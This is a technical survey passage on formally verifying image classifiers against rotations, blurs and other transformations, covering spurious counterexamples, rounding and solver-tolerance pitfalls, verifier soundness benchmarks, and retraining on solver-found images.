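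$$x = 5\cos\varphi - \sin\varphi, \qquad y = 5\sin\varphi + \cos\varphi .$$

While $x$ lies between 3 and 5 and $y$ between 1 and 3, the new pixel has the value

$$\tfrac14\big[p_{5,1}(x-3)(3-y) + p_{3,1}(5-x)(3-y) + p_{5,3}(x-3)(y-1) + p_{3,3}(5-x)(y-1)\big].$$

At 0.2 radians, or about 11°, the blend is 44% of pixel (5, 1), 41% of (5, 3), 8% of (3, 1) and 7% of (3, 3). The original pixel values are known, but the weights contain sines, cosines and the product $xy$, which equals $12\sin 2\varphi + 5\cos 2\varphi$. The formula also changes whenever the sampling point crosses into another square of the grid, because a different set of four pixels then surrounds it. This point crosses $y = 3$ at about 25° and $x = 3$ at about 43°, so covering rotations up to 45° takes three formulas for this one pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with its own curve that changes formula at its own angles.

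The table gives the paper's sampling points and pixel values, next to two lines that Balunović and colleagues compute as lower bounds.

| Angle (radians) | Sampling point | Pixel value | First line, $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$ | Shifted line, $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (4.88, 1.49) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | (4.70, 1.97) | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | (4.22, 2.87) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
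| 0.5 | (3.91, 3.27) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | (3.18, 3.99) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 0.785 (45°) | (2.83, 4.24) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

### Enclosing the curve between two lines

DeepG, their tool, finds these limits in three steps. It evaluates the pixel at a few random angles, here the first five in the table, and solves a small linear program for the line that stays below all five values with the smallest average gap to them. Nothing constrains the line at other angles, so it lies above the true value at 45° and gives 1.07 at 0°, which is above the maximum pixel value.

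The second step bounds the largest such violation. DeepG computes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gap between line and curve can change. If the limit is 3 per radian, for example, then on an interval 0.02 radians wide the gap can exceed its midpoint value by at most 0.03. DeepG keeps dividing the interval with the largest possible violation until the bound is within a tolerance of the largest violation found. For this pixel, with a tolerance of 0.02, it finds 0.08. The third step lowers the line by their sum, 0.10, so that it lies at or below the curve at every angle from 0° to 45°. A second line bounds the curve from above in the same way.

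DeepG passes the lines to DeepPoly, a verifier that carries linear bounds through the network layer by layer and ends with a lower bound on the score margin. A positive bound proves robustness, but otherwise the result is inconclusive, and there is no angle to recover because DeepPoly never solves for a particular image. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) reran DeepG on 100 MNIST digits, 98 of which the network classified correctly. With rotations from −30° to 30° split into 6° intervals, DeepG proved 86 of the 98 robust and left the other 12 undecided.

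### Solutions that match no rotation

A MILP solver returns an angle. The lines bound each pixel in terms of $\varphi$, so the program needs $\varphi$ as a variable shared by all pixels, and a solution gives it a value. Suppose the value is 0.5. The pixel in the table should then be 0.79, but the lower line allows anything down to 0.52. If the classifier errs only when this pixel is below 0.6, the solver can set it to 0.55 and report a failure. Actually rotating the digit by 0.5 radians gives a pixel value of 0.79 and a correct classification. Some angle between 0.5 and 0.7 gives this pixel the value 0.55, but that rotation changes the other pixels too. The perturbation layer in VENUS causes spurious counterexamples for the same reason, but its slack is the same for every pixel and every angle.

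In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reduce the slack by using two lines on each side. The pixel must lie above both lower lines and below both upper lines, so the limits can follow one bend in the curve. They find the lines by sampling and then shift them by a Lipschitz bound, much as DeepG does. Their printed algorithm returns the largest violation found, but the shift must also include the tolerance, as in DeepG, or the limits may fail slightly at some angles. They then ran VENUS with both kinds of limit on 50 random MNIST digits, allowing 30 minutes per query. MLP2 and MLP6 are fully connected networks with 2 and 6 layers of 256 neurons, and CONV has two convolutional layers.

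| Network | Transformation | Verified, one line | Verified, two lines | Falsified, one line | Falsified, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP2 | Rotation, 5° | 26% | 28% | 74% | 72% |
| MLP2 | Shearing, 0.2 | 20% | 26% | 80% | 74% |
| MLP6 | Rotation, 15° | 0% | 2% | 12% | 32% |
| MLP6 | Shearing, 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% |
| CONV | Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| CONV | Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 2% | 0% |

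The MLP2 rows suggest that some of the counterexamples counted in the falsified shares were invalid, although Batten and colleagues describe them as valid. VENUS decided every MLP2 query. With one line per side, it reported a counterexample to shearing for 40 of the 50 digits. With two lines, it proved 13 digits robust, up from 10. If both runs used the same digits, VENUS had reported counterexamples for three digits on which no allowed shear fools the network. The rotation row implies at least one more such case. The paper doesn't describe running the network on the image rebuilt from the recovered parameter, which would have exposed all four.

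The tighter limits probably produced more counterexamples in the MLP6 rows by speeding up the search. For shearing, the average query took 778 seconds instead of 1,591, so fewer searches ran out of time. Batten and colleagues attribute the increase to the tightness itself, but tighter limits leave fewer false images to find.

Adding more lines helps only up to a point, because the limits always form a convex set. If the set contains two images with their angles, it also contains every blend of the two at the blended angle. The pixel in the first table is 0.98 at 0.1 radians and 0.44 at 0.7, so any convex set containing both points must also include 0.62 at 0.5 radians, where the true value is 0.79. Over a wide range of angles, a blend can be unlike any true rotation of the digit. For example, averaging a digit turned 30° to the left with the same digit turned 30° to the right gives two overlaid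 copies with a blended angle of 0°. A solver may return that image as a counterexample, and rebuilding the image from the recovered angle then gives the original digit.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, prove the matching limit for verifiers that rely on linear bounds. If one pass of such a verifier certifies a set of images, it also certifies every blend of them. They point out that blends of rotated copies of an image can belong to a different class. A classifier that labels those blends correctly will fail verification, however robust it is to rotation, so a wide range of angles has to be split into smaller ranges.

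### Splitting the range of angles

Semantify-NN, a tool by Mohapatra and colleagues, adds the rotation to the front of the network as a layer whose only input is the angle, so running the layer on any angle rebuilds the exact image. The layer is hard to verify because a given original pixel contributes nothing to a given output pixel at most angles, but up to its full value within a very small range of angles. Linear bounds were loose even over 2°, and Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that plain splitting would need around 40,000 pieces.

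Their remedy, implicit splitting, computes the range of every neuron separately for each piece, merges those ranges, and builds one shared set of linear bounds from the result. This avoids most of the computation needed to verify each piece separately. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified angle over 200 test images was 0.63° without splitting, 2.5° with ten implicit pieces, and 46.2° with intervals of 0.5° that each had 100 implicit pieces. The linear-bound verifiers return no counterexamples, so the failing angles come from a separate grid search, which found the first failure at 51.4° on average. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the average certified angle was 10.7° and the average first failure was at 30.8°, which left a gap of about 20° where neither method could determine whether the classifier fails.

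Semantify-NN also interpolates differently from DeepG. It weights each pixel by 1 minus its straight-line distance in pixels from the sampling point, then normalises the weights. If the sampling point is a quarter of a pixel from an original pixel both horizontally and vertically, that pixel gets a weight of 61%, compared with 56% under DeepG's bilinear interpolation. An angle recovered with one tool should therefore be run back through that tool's own layer, especially when the score margin is small.

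Batten and colleagues argue against splitting because every piece needs its own verifier call. On a benchmark that both papers use, the results of Cohen and colleagues favour it. Their tool, Super-DeepG, computes DeepG's kind of limits on a graphics processor. It replaces the linear program with a direct formula, using the fact that the best line always touches a sampled value, and checks a fixed grid of intervals in place of the step-by-step search. For MNIST rotations of up to 30° either way:

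| Method | Piece size | Proved robust, of 100 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48.4 |
| Two lines per side, with VENUS | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.40 |

Cohen and colleagues took the VENUS row from the earlier publication, and the tools ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. With 1° pieces, both tools proved all 98 correctly classified digits robust, so the 12 digits that DeepG had left undecided at 6° had no failing rotation. Retraining this network on false images that a solver found inside the wider limits would have targeted a weakness to rotation that the network didn't have.

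Smaller pieces don't make up for crude limits, though. On a CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 10°, the interval-based method FGV certified 23% of the images with pieces of 0.00002°, and still 23% when Cohen and colleagues made the pieces ten times smaller. Super-DeepG certified 65% with pieces of 1°. Splitting also takes a lot of computation when a transformation has several parameters. For example, cutting shifts of up to one pixel along both axes into steps of 0.2 pixels makes 100 pieces.

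Splitting the range at a recovered angle may be more efficient than fixing the piece sizes in advance, the method used in the experiments above. If the classifier labels the rebuilt image correctly, the developer splits the range at that angle, computes new limits for both parts and searches again. The limits tighten as the pieces shrink, which eventually excludes the false image. The loop still needs a stopping rule, because if two classes tie exactly at some angle, every piece containing that angle stays undecided. If the loop stops with a piece still undecided, the developer should report "unknown".

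Over-approximation can also help the developer. For geometric changes, *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) presents a method that searches for a region of parameters and uses DeepG's limits to prove that the classifier errs on every image in it. The limits contain all the images the region produces, along with some that no setting in the region produces, so a proof that covers them all shows that every parameter setting in the region gives a real adversarial example.

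### Blur and sharpening

Rotated copies of an image lie on a curve in pixel space, and the space between the curve and its convex enclosure is where the false images come from. For blurs, Brückner and Lomuscio avoid the problem by choosing a family of images that lies on a straight line. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, and a small matrix called a kernel lists the weights. They let a single strength $z$ move the kernel linearly from one that leaves the image unchanged, at $z = 0$, to the full blur, at $z = 1$. The kernel is then $K = zA + B$ with constant matrices $A$ and $B$. Since convolution (written $*$) is linear, the image is

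$$I * K = z\,(I * A) + I * B .$$

For a diagonal motion blur of size 3, the centre weight is $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}z$ and two opposite corners get $\tfrac{1}{3}z$ each. A pixel with value 0.9 and corner neighbours of 0.3 and 0 becomes $0.9 - 0.5z$, which is 0.7 at $z = 0.4$. Both convolutions use known numbers, so a tool computes them once and stores the results as the weights of a layer in front of the network.

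The extended network's only input is $z$, so a counterexample is a single number. Substituting it into the formula gives the misclassified image, and the encoding of the blur cannot make that image spurious. The verifier may still approximate the ReLUs, but it can divide the range of $z$ until those approximations are good enough. In the experiments on MNIST and on ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, an updated version of VENUS resolved every query for these blurs without timing out.

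The 45 MNIST queries used three fully connected networks. With a box blur of size 3, which averages each pixel with its eight neighbours, and any strength up to 1, VENUS proved 44 robust and falsified one. At size 9, it proved 9 robust and falsified 36. Sharpening at size 9 was much less harmful, with 43 proved robust and 2 falsified. On ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10, the box blur of size 9 left 10 of 50 images robust. The number proved robust never rises as the range of strengths widens, as expected if the encoding is exact. The paper does not list the strengths at which the networks failed.

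Brückner and Lomuscio also ran an earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which gives each pixel its own interval covering every value in its neighbourhood. This allows any kernel of the given size, but it also allows different pixels to take values that would require different kernels. At size 3 the method returned a counterexample for all 45 MNIST queries, although the box-blur encoding proved robustness against box blur for 44 of those queries. Brückner and Lomuscio describe such counterexamples as hard to interpret. No single $z$ explains them, so they give little information about which blur the training data lacks.

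The image produced by a recovered $z$ can still differ from a real photograph in two ways. At half strength, the image is an equal mix of the sharp picture and the fully blurred one, which differs from what a camera records when it moves half as far. Sharpening can also push pixels outside their valid range. A pixel of 0.9 whose four nearest neighbours average 0.3 becomes $0.9 + 0.6z$ at size 3, which exceeds 1 once $z$ passes one sixth. An ordinary image file would cut that value off at 1, and the network might classify the saved image correctly. The paper's layer has no such cut-off, while Semantify-NN builds one into its brightness and contrast layer with two extra ReLUs.

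### Camera motion and sensor blur

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends these methods to the camera's position and orientation. A homography is the mapping between two photographs of the same flat surface. The paper derives a closed formula for pixel values in terms of the camera parameters and encloses the result with Lipschitz bounds. Tests in the paper found weaknesses to changes of viewpoint in benchmark networks and in a runway classifier. A failing camera position would be more useful to an engineer than a failing angle on a stored picture, because it shows where to take the next training photograph. For Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues measure the share of images certified and the time per image, and an image that fails certification comes with no failing parameter.

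*veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, replaces the difficult function instead of enclosing it. Current verifiers cannot process the blur model that the sensor's manufacturer supplied, so the engineers trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The network's four inputs are the horizontal and vertical offset, the amount of blur and the intensity of the target, so a solution contains all four parameters. The engineers argue that the imitation error is negligible next to the sensor's own noise. Proofs with DeepG's limits always hold for the true rotations, and only the counterexamples are in doubt, but here a proof also covers only the images that the small network produces, unless the limits include its error. A recovered set of four parameters has to go through the manufacturer's own blur model, and the resulting image through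 the detector, before it counts as a failure.

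## Checking that the recovered image is misclassified

With a perturbation layer, or a pair of linear bounds around a rotation, the solver can return images that no allowed change produces. An exact encoding rules those out, but the classifier can still label a recovered image correctly. The solver treats pixels and scores as real numbers and allows tiny violations of its constraints, whereas the classifier reads a stored image and computes with rounded numbers. If a solution lies very close to the boundary between two classes, these differences can put the image back on the correct side.

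### Ties and 8-bit pixels

In the three-pixel classifier, the second pixel is $0.65 + \nu$ once the picture has moved. A then scores $0.15 + \nu$ and B scores 0.1, so the two classes tie at $\nu = -0.05$. The misclassification constraint allows this value because a MILP can express "at most" and "at least" but not "strictly less than". The predicted class then depends on how the classifier's software breaks ties. NumPy and PyTorch return whichever tied class comes first, so a classifier that lists A before B still classifies the image correctly as A.

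Exact ties are more common than expected because many solvers return corner points of the feasible region. Here, with the shift in place, the corners are $\nu = -0.1$ and $\nu = -0.05$, and the second is a tie. Published definitions treat ties differently. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, count a tie as a violation of robustness, while Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, require the correct class to score strictly less than another class. The strict rule is safer for choosing training images.

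Now suppose the solver returns $\nu = -0.051$. The second pixel is 0.599, A scores 0.099, and the answer is B. But a saved image stores each pixel as an integer from 0 to 255, so 0.599 × 255 = 152.745 rounds to 153, and 153/255 is exactly 0.6. The saved image therefore produces a tie instead of B.

The classifier's output then depends on the number format, because binary arithmetic cannot represent 0.6 or 0.1 exactly. In double precision, 0.6 − 0.5 is slightly less than the stored value of 0.1, so the classifier outputs B. In single precision, which is common for neural networks, the difference is about 0.00000002 more than the stored value, so the classifier outputs A.

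Gradient-based attacks have the same problem. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely matters for FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but that their own attack makes such small changes that they could not ignore rounding. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that when an iterative attack stops just past the decision boundary, rounding sometimes returns the image to its true class. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) reports that almost all the published attacks it reviewed produce real-valued images, and that rounding affects 29 methods. Shifting a stored image by whole pixels requires no rounding, but changing brightness or contrast, averaging, and interpolating usually do.

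Rounding can also take an image outside the allowed set. If each pixel may change by at most 0.1, the limit is 25.5 levels in the stored image, and a change at that limit can round to 26 levels, or about 0.102. The developer has to round such a pixel towards its original value.

### The margin that survives rounding

The remedy is to ask the solver for a wrong answer with room to spare. Rounding to the nearest level moves a pixel by at most half a level, $0.5/255 \approx 0.00196$. In the example, B leads A by $0.6 - t_2$, so moving the second pixel $t_2$ by 0.00196 changes the lead by the same amount. Any lead above 0.00196 survives. Replacing $f_A \le f_B$ with

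$$f_A + 0.002 \le f_B$$

limits $\nu$ to −0.052 or less. At $\nu = -0.052$ the second pixel is 0.598, which rounds to 152/255, or about 0.596, and B still leads by about 0.004. Bastani and colleagues also put a margin into their linear programs.

For a general network, let $g(x) = f_j(x) - f_\ell(x)$ be the lead of a wrong class $j$ over the correct class $\ell$. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast this lead can change:

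$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L \max_i |x_i - x_i'| .$$

If the inequality holds over a region that contains both the solver's image $x$ and its rounded version, the wrong class keeps its lead whenever

$$g(x) > \frac{L}{510} .$$

A program that truncates instead of rounding to the nearest level can move a pixel by almost a full level, so the required margin doubles.

In the three-pixel example, $L = 1$ because only one pixel matters and the lead changes one for one with it. Real images need a larger margin. If the lead changed linearly at a rate of 0.1 for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, $L$ would be 78.4 and the margin about 0.15. This margin is enough even if every rounding error favours the correct class. If the errors were independent, the lead would typically change by only about 0.003, roughly a fiftieth of the margin. An image can therefore fail the condition and still be misclassified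 after rounding.

A crude value of $L$ can be computed from the weights by finding the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any neuron in each layer, multiplying these sums together, and doubling the result because $g$ compares two scores. ReLUs never increase a difference, so the bound is valid, but it is usually far too large for deep networks. A better, local bound is available if no ReLU changes state while the pixels move by up to 1/510. The network is then linear in that range, and $L$ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of $g$ with respect to the pixels. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) extends the study of Lipschitz conditions to networks that run in floating point.

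If the query requires a margin, however, "unsatisfiable" means only that no allowed image gives a wrong class that much of a lead, so the classifier may still fail by less. A developer should therefore include the margin when looking for training images but not when seeking a proof. MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, can also find the allowed image that minimises the correct class's lead, which gives the failure with the largest margin. In the example, that objective would return $\nu = -0.1$, the strongest darkening allowed, although a change of −0.052 is enough.

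One can also repair an image after rounding. Carlini and Wagner search greedily among neighbouring whole-number pixel values, and *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether each pixel goes up or down. Both methods suit pixel noise, but when the counterexample comes from a brightness change, adjusting pixels separately destroys the property that made it easy to describe, so it is better to search for another value of $\nu$.

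### Pixels outside the valid range

Clipping can change a pixel's value much more than rounding can. The widest photometric range in the VENUS experiments allows a contrast factor of 1.5 and a brightness of 0.7, which together turn a white pixel of 1 into 2.2. Saving the image clips that value back to 1, and a small margin can't protect against a change of 1.2.

The encoding therefore has to account for the valid range. The constraint $0 \le t \le 1$ on every transformed pixel is the simplest way, but it excludes every setting that overexposes even one pixel, so a proof would not cover those settings. To include them, the encoder can add a cut-off made of two ReLUs per pixel, like the one in Semantify-NN. One exact form is

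$$\operatorname{clip}(t) = \max(0, t) - \max(0, t - 1) .$$

For $t = 2.2$ this gives $2.2 - 1.2 = 1$, and for $t = -0.3$ it gives 0. An MNIST digit needs 1,568 extra ReLUs, but the parameter limits often fix the state of many of them in advance.

### Solver tolerances

MILP solvers work in floating point and accept solutions that meet the constraints only approximately. By default, Gurobi allows a linear constraint to be off by $10^{-6}$ and a binary variable to lie up to $10^{-5}$ from a whole number. The large constant $M$ in a ReLU encoding multiplies the error in the binary variable. For an active neuron with $z = 3$, $\delta$ should be 0. If $M = 10{,}000$ and the solver sets $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the constraint $y \le z + M\delta$ allows an output of 3.1, while the real network outputs 3.

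An oversized $M$ is therefore harmless only in exact arithmetic. Tight bounds for each neuron also reduce this error. The scores stored in a solution still shouldn't count as evidence of misclassification, because they come from the solver's approximate copy of the network.

### Running the deployed network

Two correct implementations of the same network can give different outputs for the same input, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, and convolution libraries use different orders and algorithms. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel of an MNIST image by less than $10^{-6}$ and saw the scores jump irregularly, even though no ReLU changed state. They also ran the MNIST test set through several convolution routines in PyTorch, and the outputs differed between routines as early as the first layer.

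Deployment can introduce larger differences. Converting the weights to 8-bit numbers, for instance, produces a slightly different classifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that common exchange formats for networks hide the number types and numerical optimisations of the final program. The last test therefore has to use that program:

1. Rebuild the image from the recovered parameters, with the encoder's conventions for edges, zooming and interpolation. If the pixels vary independently, take them from the solution.
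2. Clip each pixel to the valid range and round it to a stored level. Save the image in a lossless format and load it again.
3. Check that the parameters, or the changes to the pixels, are still within the allowed limits.
4. Run the deployed program on the loaded image, with its usual preprocessing and hardware, and require a wrong class to lead strictly.
5. Look at the image and decide whether it still deserves its original label.

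A solver cannot do the last step, which is to check that the image still shows a recognizable digit. A shift of nine pixels can push part of a digit out of the frame, and a strong zoom can leave only a blank corner. Training on that corner with the label "7" would push the classifier towards classifying every blank image as a 7. Narrow parameter limits make such cases rarer, and a person can then inspect a sample of the images.

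If the image fails the fourth step, the developer can raise the margin and solve again. This result does not show that the classifier is robust. The image may still be useful as ordinary training data if its label is right, but counting it as a counterexample would overstate the number of classifier failures.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers applies much the same test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers ignore the scores a tool submits and run its input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing saved networks. Earlier editions allowed small violations of the specification, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" just outside the specification.

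The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. If the output misses the required condition by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool gets full points, but the organisers cannot use its answer to penalise another tool that claimed a proof. The saved three-pixel image would fall into this category in single precision. Ladner and colleagues concede that using a fixed program makes borderline verdicts reproducible but does not settle them for other implementations. A new tool, Agate, produced invalid counterexamples because of a late bug in the code that processed them.

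### When a verifier misses a counterexample

Numerical errors can also make a verifier report that a network is robust when a counterexample exists. The solver then returns no image, so checking recovered images cannot reveal the error. A developer who retrains until the verifier finds no more counterexamples may therefore stop too early.

Jia and Rinard searched for false claims of robustness by MIPVerify in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with PGD images. They darkened a correctly classified image until the verifier was about to change its verdict from robust to not robust. They then used the verifier to find the allowed image on which the correct class had the smallest lead, and changed small patches of it at random, by up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ at a time. They tried 32 images from each data set with five PyTorch convolution routines, 320 cases in all, and found a real counterexample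 in 82. Winograd convolution, a faster routine with larger rounding errors, produced counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases, and the other four routines in between 8 and 18 each.

These counterexamples disprove the verifier's claims but would make poor training images. Each lies next to the image with the smallest lead in the allowed box, so moving elsewhere in the box, for example by rounding, would normally make the network classify the image correctly again. The largest initial lead that the random search overcame was only 0.00032. For an ordinary network, the evidence suggests that errors occur close to the decision boundary.

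A network designed to fool the verifier can produce much larger errors. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built one around a neuron that adds $10^{17}$, $-10^{17}$ and 1. The exact sum is 1, but in double precision $10^{17} + 1$ rounds to $10^{17}$, so the result is 0 unless the 1 is added last. The deployed network adds it last and the neuron turns on, but the solver's calculation loses the 1, so the neuron appears to be always off.

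Zombori and colleagues used this neuron as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, the classifier adds one to its normal answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST digit, and the allowed change was 0.1, so every test image had a counterexample. MIPVerify reported errors for 4.38% of the images, the same share as for the classifier without the switch. Weights of $10^{17}$ would look suspicious, but they also fooled the verifier with smaller networks that spread such a weight over 20 or 50 layers.

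They defend against this by randomly changing every weight by about one part in a billion before verification. The huge terms then no longer cancel, which disables the switch about half the time. In a perturbed copy where the switch still worked, the verifier found it for 98.3% of the test images. For the classifier without the switch, the same perturbation did not change the verdict on any test image. A developer checking a network from an untrusted source can repeat the test with several perturbations, though this defends against only one kind of attack.

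Jia and Rinard warn against a simpler fix, which is to verify a slightly larger $\varepsilon$ than needed and claim the smaller one. Without a bound on the numerical error, nobody knows whether the margin is large enough. A sound verifier can instead round all its bounds outwards, but this requires knowing how the deployed program performs its computations. Another option is to quantise the network. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, each exact sum of products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. Rounding to the nearest multiple then recovers the exact sum, as long as the accumulated error stays below half that step.

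Programming mistakes can also cause false proofs. These mistakes are hard to detect on difficult problems, where attacks find no counterexample and no other tool can determine whether one exists. SoundnessBench, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, provides problems with known answers. To make each problem, Zhou and colleagues choose a random image, place a counterexample near the edge of the allowed box, and train a network to misclassify that counterexample. They also train the network adversarially to classify the rest of the box correctly.

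These aims conflict, so the training needs two adjustments. The loss stops rewarding the wrong class once it leads by 0.01, because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier to find. The adversarial part of the training reuses attack images from the last 300 passes, not just the newest. In tests on one architecture, training with only the newest images left no hidden counterexamples. After training, Zhou and colleagues discarded every planted counterexample that PGD (1,000 starts of 5,000 steps) or AutoAttack (a standard combination of attacks) could expose, which left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 small networks.

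Three of the verifiers they tested reported proofs for some of these cases. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can split a hard problem by neuron state or by input region, so each has two results.

| Network and input size | $\varepsilon$ | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, neuron / input | NeuralSAT, neuron / input | Marabou 2023 |
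|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 3 × 5 × 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 1 × 5 × 5 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 3 × 5 × 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 1 × 5 × 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 3 × 5 × 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both used a library called auto_LiRPA. It assumed that the averaging window in a pooling layer always moves by its own width, and it silently gave wrong bounds when that was false. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed it, since they agreed on the wrong answer. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver but did not find the exact cause.

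The 2024 version of Marabou and another verifier, PyRAT, made no false claims, although neither supports the vision transformers. Passing is limited evidence, because a tool that runs out of time on every problem also passes. On the average-pooling networks, neither tool proved any of the ordinary cases included for comparison. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately narrowed the bounds inside α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and no false proof appeared until they had narrowed them by at least 26%, so the benchmark can miss smaller errors.

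Many of the planted images would also fail the 8-bit test. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distances from a planted image to a correctly classified one were 0.00026 and 0.00073. With pixels between −1 and 1, rounding to 256 levels can move each pixel by up to 0.0039. The planted images are valid tests of a verifier's proof, but a developer who saved them for retraining might find that the classifier already classifies them correctly.

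## Retraining a digit classifier on solver-generated transformations

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also ran one experiment in which they retrained a classifier on images that VENUS had generated. They first trained a convolutional network on the 60,000 MNIST training images, and it classified 19% of transformed digits correctly. VENUS then produced more than 10,000 images by combining the transformations it can encode. After they added these to the training set and retrained, accuracy on transformed digits was 26%. They give the experiment one paragraph and stress that they were not aiming to build robust networks.

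### What the seven-point gain can show

The retrained network still mislabelled about three in four transformed digits, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. Kouvaros and Lomuscio don't say how they chose the transformed test images, which makes both accuracy figures hard to interpret. If they had used only confirmed counterexamples to the first network, its accuracy would have been 0%, so the test set must have included other images. These could have been generated by random draws from the parameter ranges, or they could have been counterexamples to a different network.

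Some of the test digits may also have been unreadable, for example after a strong zoom. The best attainable accuracy depends on how many such images the test set contained, so 26% could be far below it or fairly close to it.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also don't report the number of test images. With 100 images, as in the verification experiments, the difference between the two percentages would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a gain of 7 points would be weak evidence of improvement. With 10,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. Even then, the same network trained twice from different starting weights can reach different accuracies, and they report only one run.

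The most serious gap is the lack of a control. The retrained network was trained on more images than the first one, the new images were transformed, and a solver had selected them. Any of these differences could have raised the accuracy. Retraining a second network on 10,000 randomly transformed digits would have isolated the solver's contribution, and retraining a third on examples from a gradient-based attack would have shown whether a search that needs less computation works as well. There is also no figure for clean accuracy after retraining, so the gain may have come with lower accuracy on ordinary digits.

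Random sampling would have been a strong alternative to the solver here. The first network misclassified 81% of the test images. If those images were drawn at random from the ranges that VENUS searched, about 12,300 random draws would have supplied 10,000 misclassified digits, and a small network can classify that many images in seconds. In the verification experiments, VENUS took between 1 and 48 seconds on average to decide a query with a single transformation. At 3 seconds each, 10,000 queries take more than eight hours.

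The run shows that solver-generated images can serve as training data, and that one network did somewhat better on one set of transformed digits after training on them. It provides no evidence that the images had to come from a solver, and none about worst-case accuracy.

### Three searches over rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) carried out much of the missing comparison in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, but without a solver and with only rotations and shifts. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each transformation is defined by an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift.

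They searched this space in three ways:

- The gradient-based search starts from random parameters and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent. Backpropagation carries the derivative of the loss through the interpolated image to the three parameters, so the search changes the angle and shifts and never edits pixels directly.
- Grid search tries 5 values for each shift and 31 angles, 775 combinations in all, and looks for any that the classifier gets wrong.
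- Worst-of-$k$ draws $k$ random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst. In the experiments, $k$ was 10.

The table shows the accuracy remaining under each search. In "random" training, every training image received a new random transformation from the allowed range at each step.

| Data set, training | Unmodified | One random draw | Gradient | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
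| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, random | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.78% | 98.33% | 95.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 90.02% | 90.92% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random | 65.96% | 68.60% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

Ten random draws found more failures than 200 gradient steps in every row. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the gradient search did about as well as a single random draw. In the last row, accuracy under the gradient search was slightly higher than on unmodified photographs. A perfect search could not have raised accuracy, because it could have left each photograph unchanged.

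The grid result is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, though Engstrom and colleagues treat it as the true worst case. On MNIST, the grid tests shifts of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels along each axis, so it skips 40 of the 49 whole-pixel shifts in that range, as well as every angle between its 2° steps.

### Why the gradient does poorly with three parameters

For a few images, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift. The surfaces had many low peaks, and a search that only climbs stops at the first peak it reaches. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that fooled a classifier also formed separate groups, with correctly classified angles between them.

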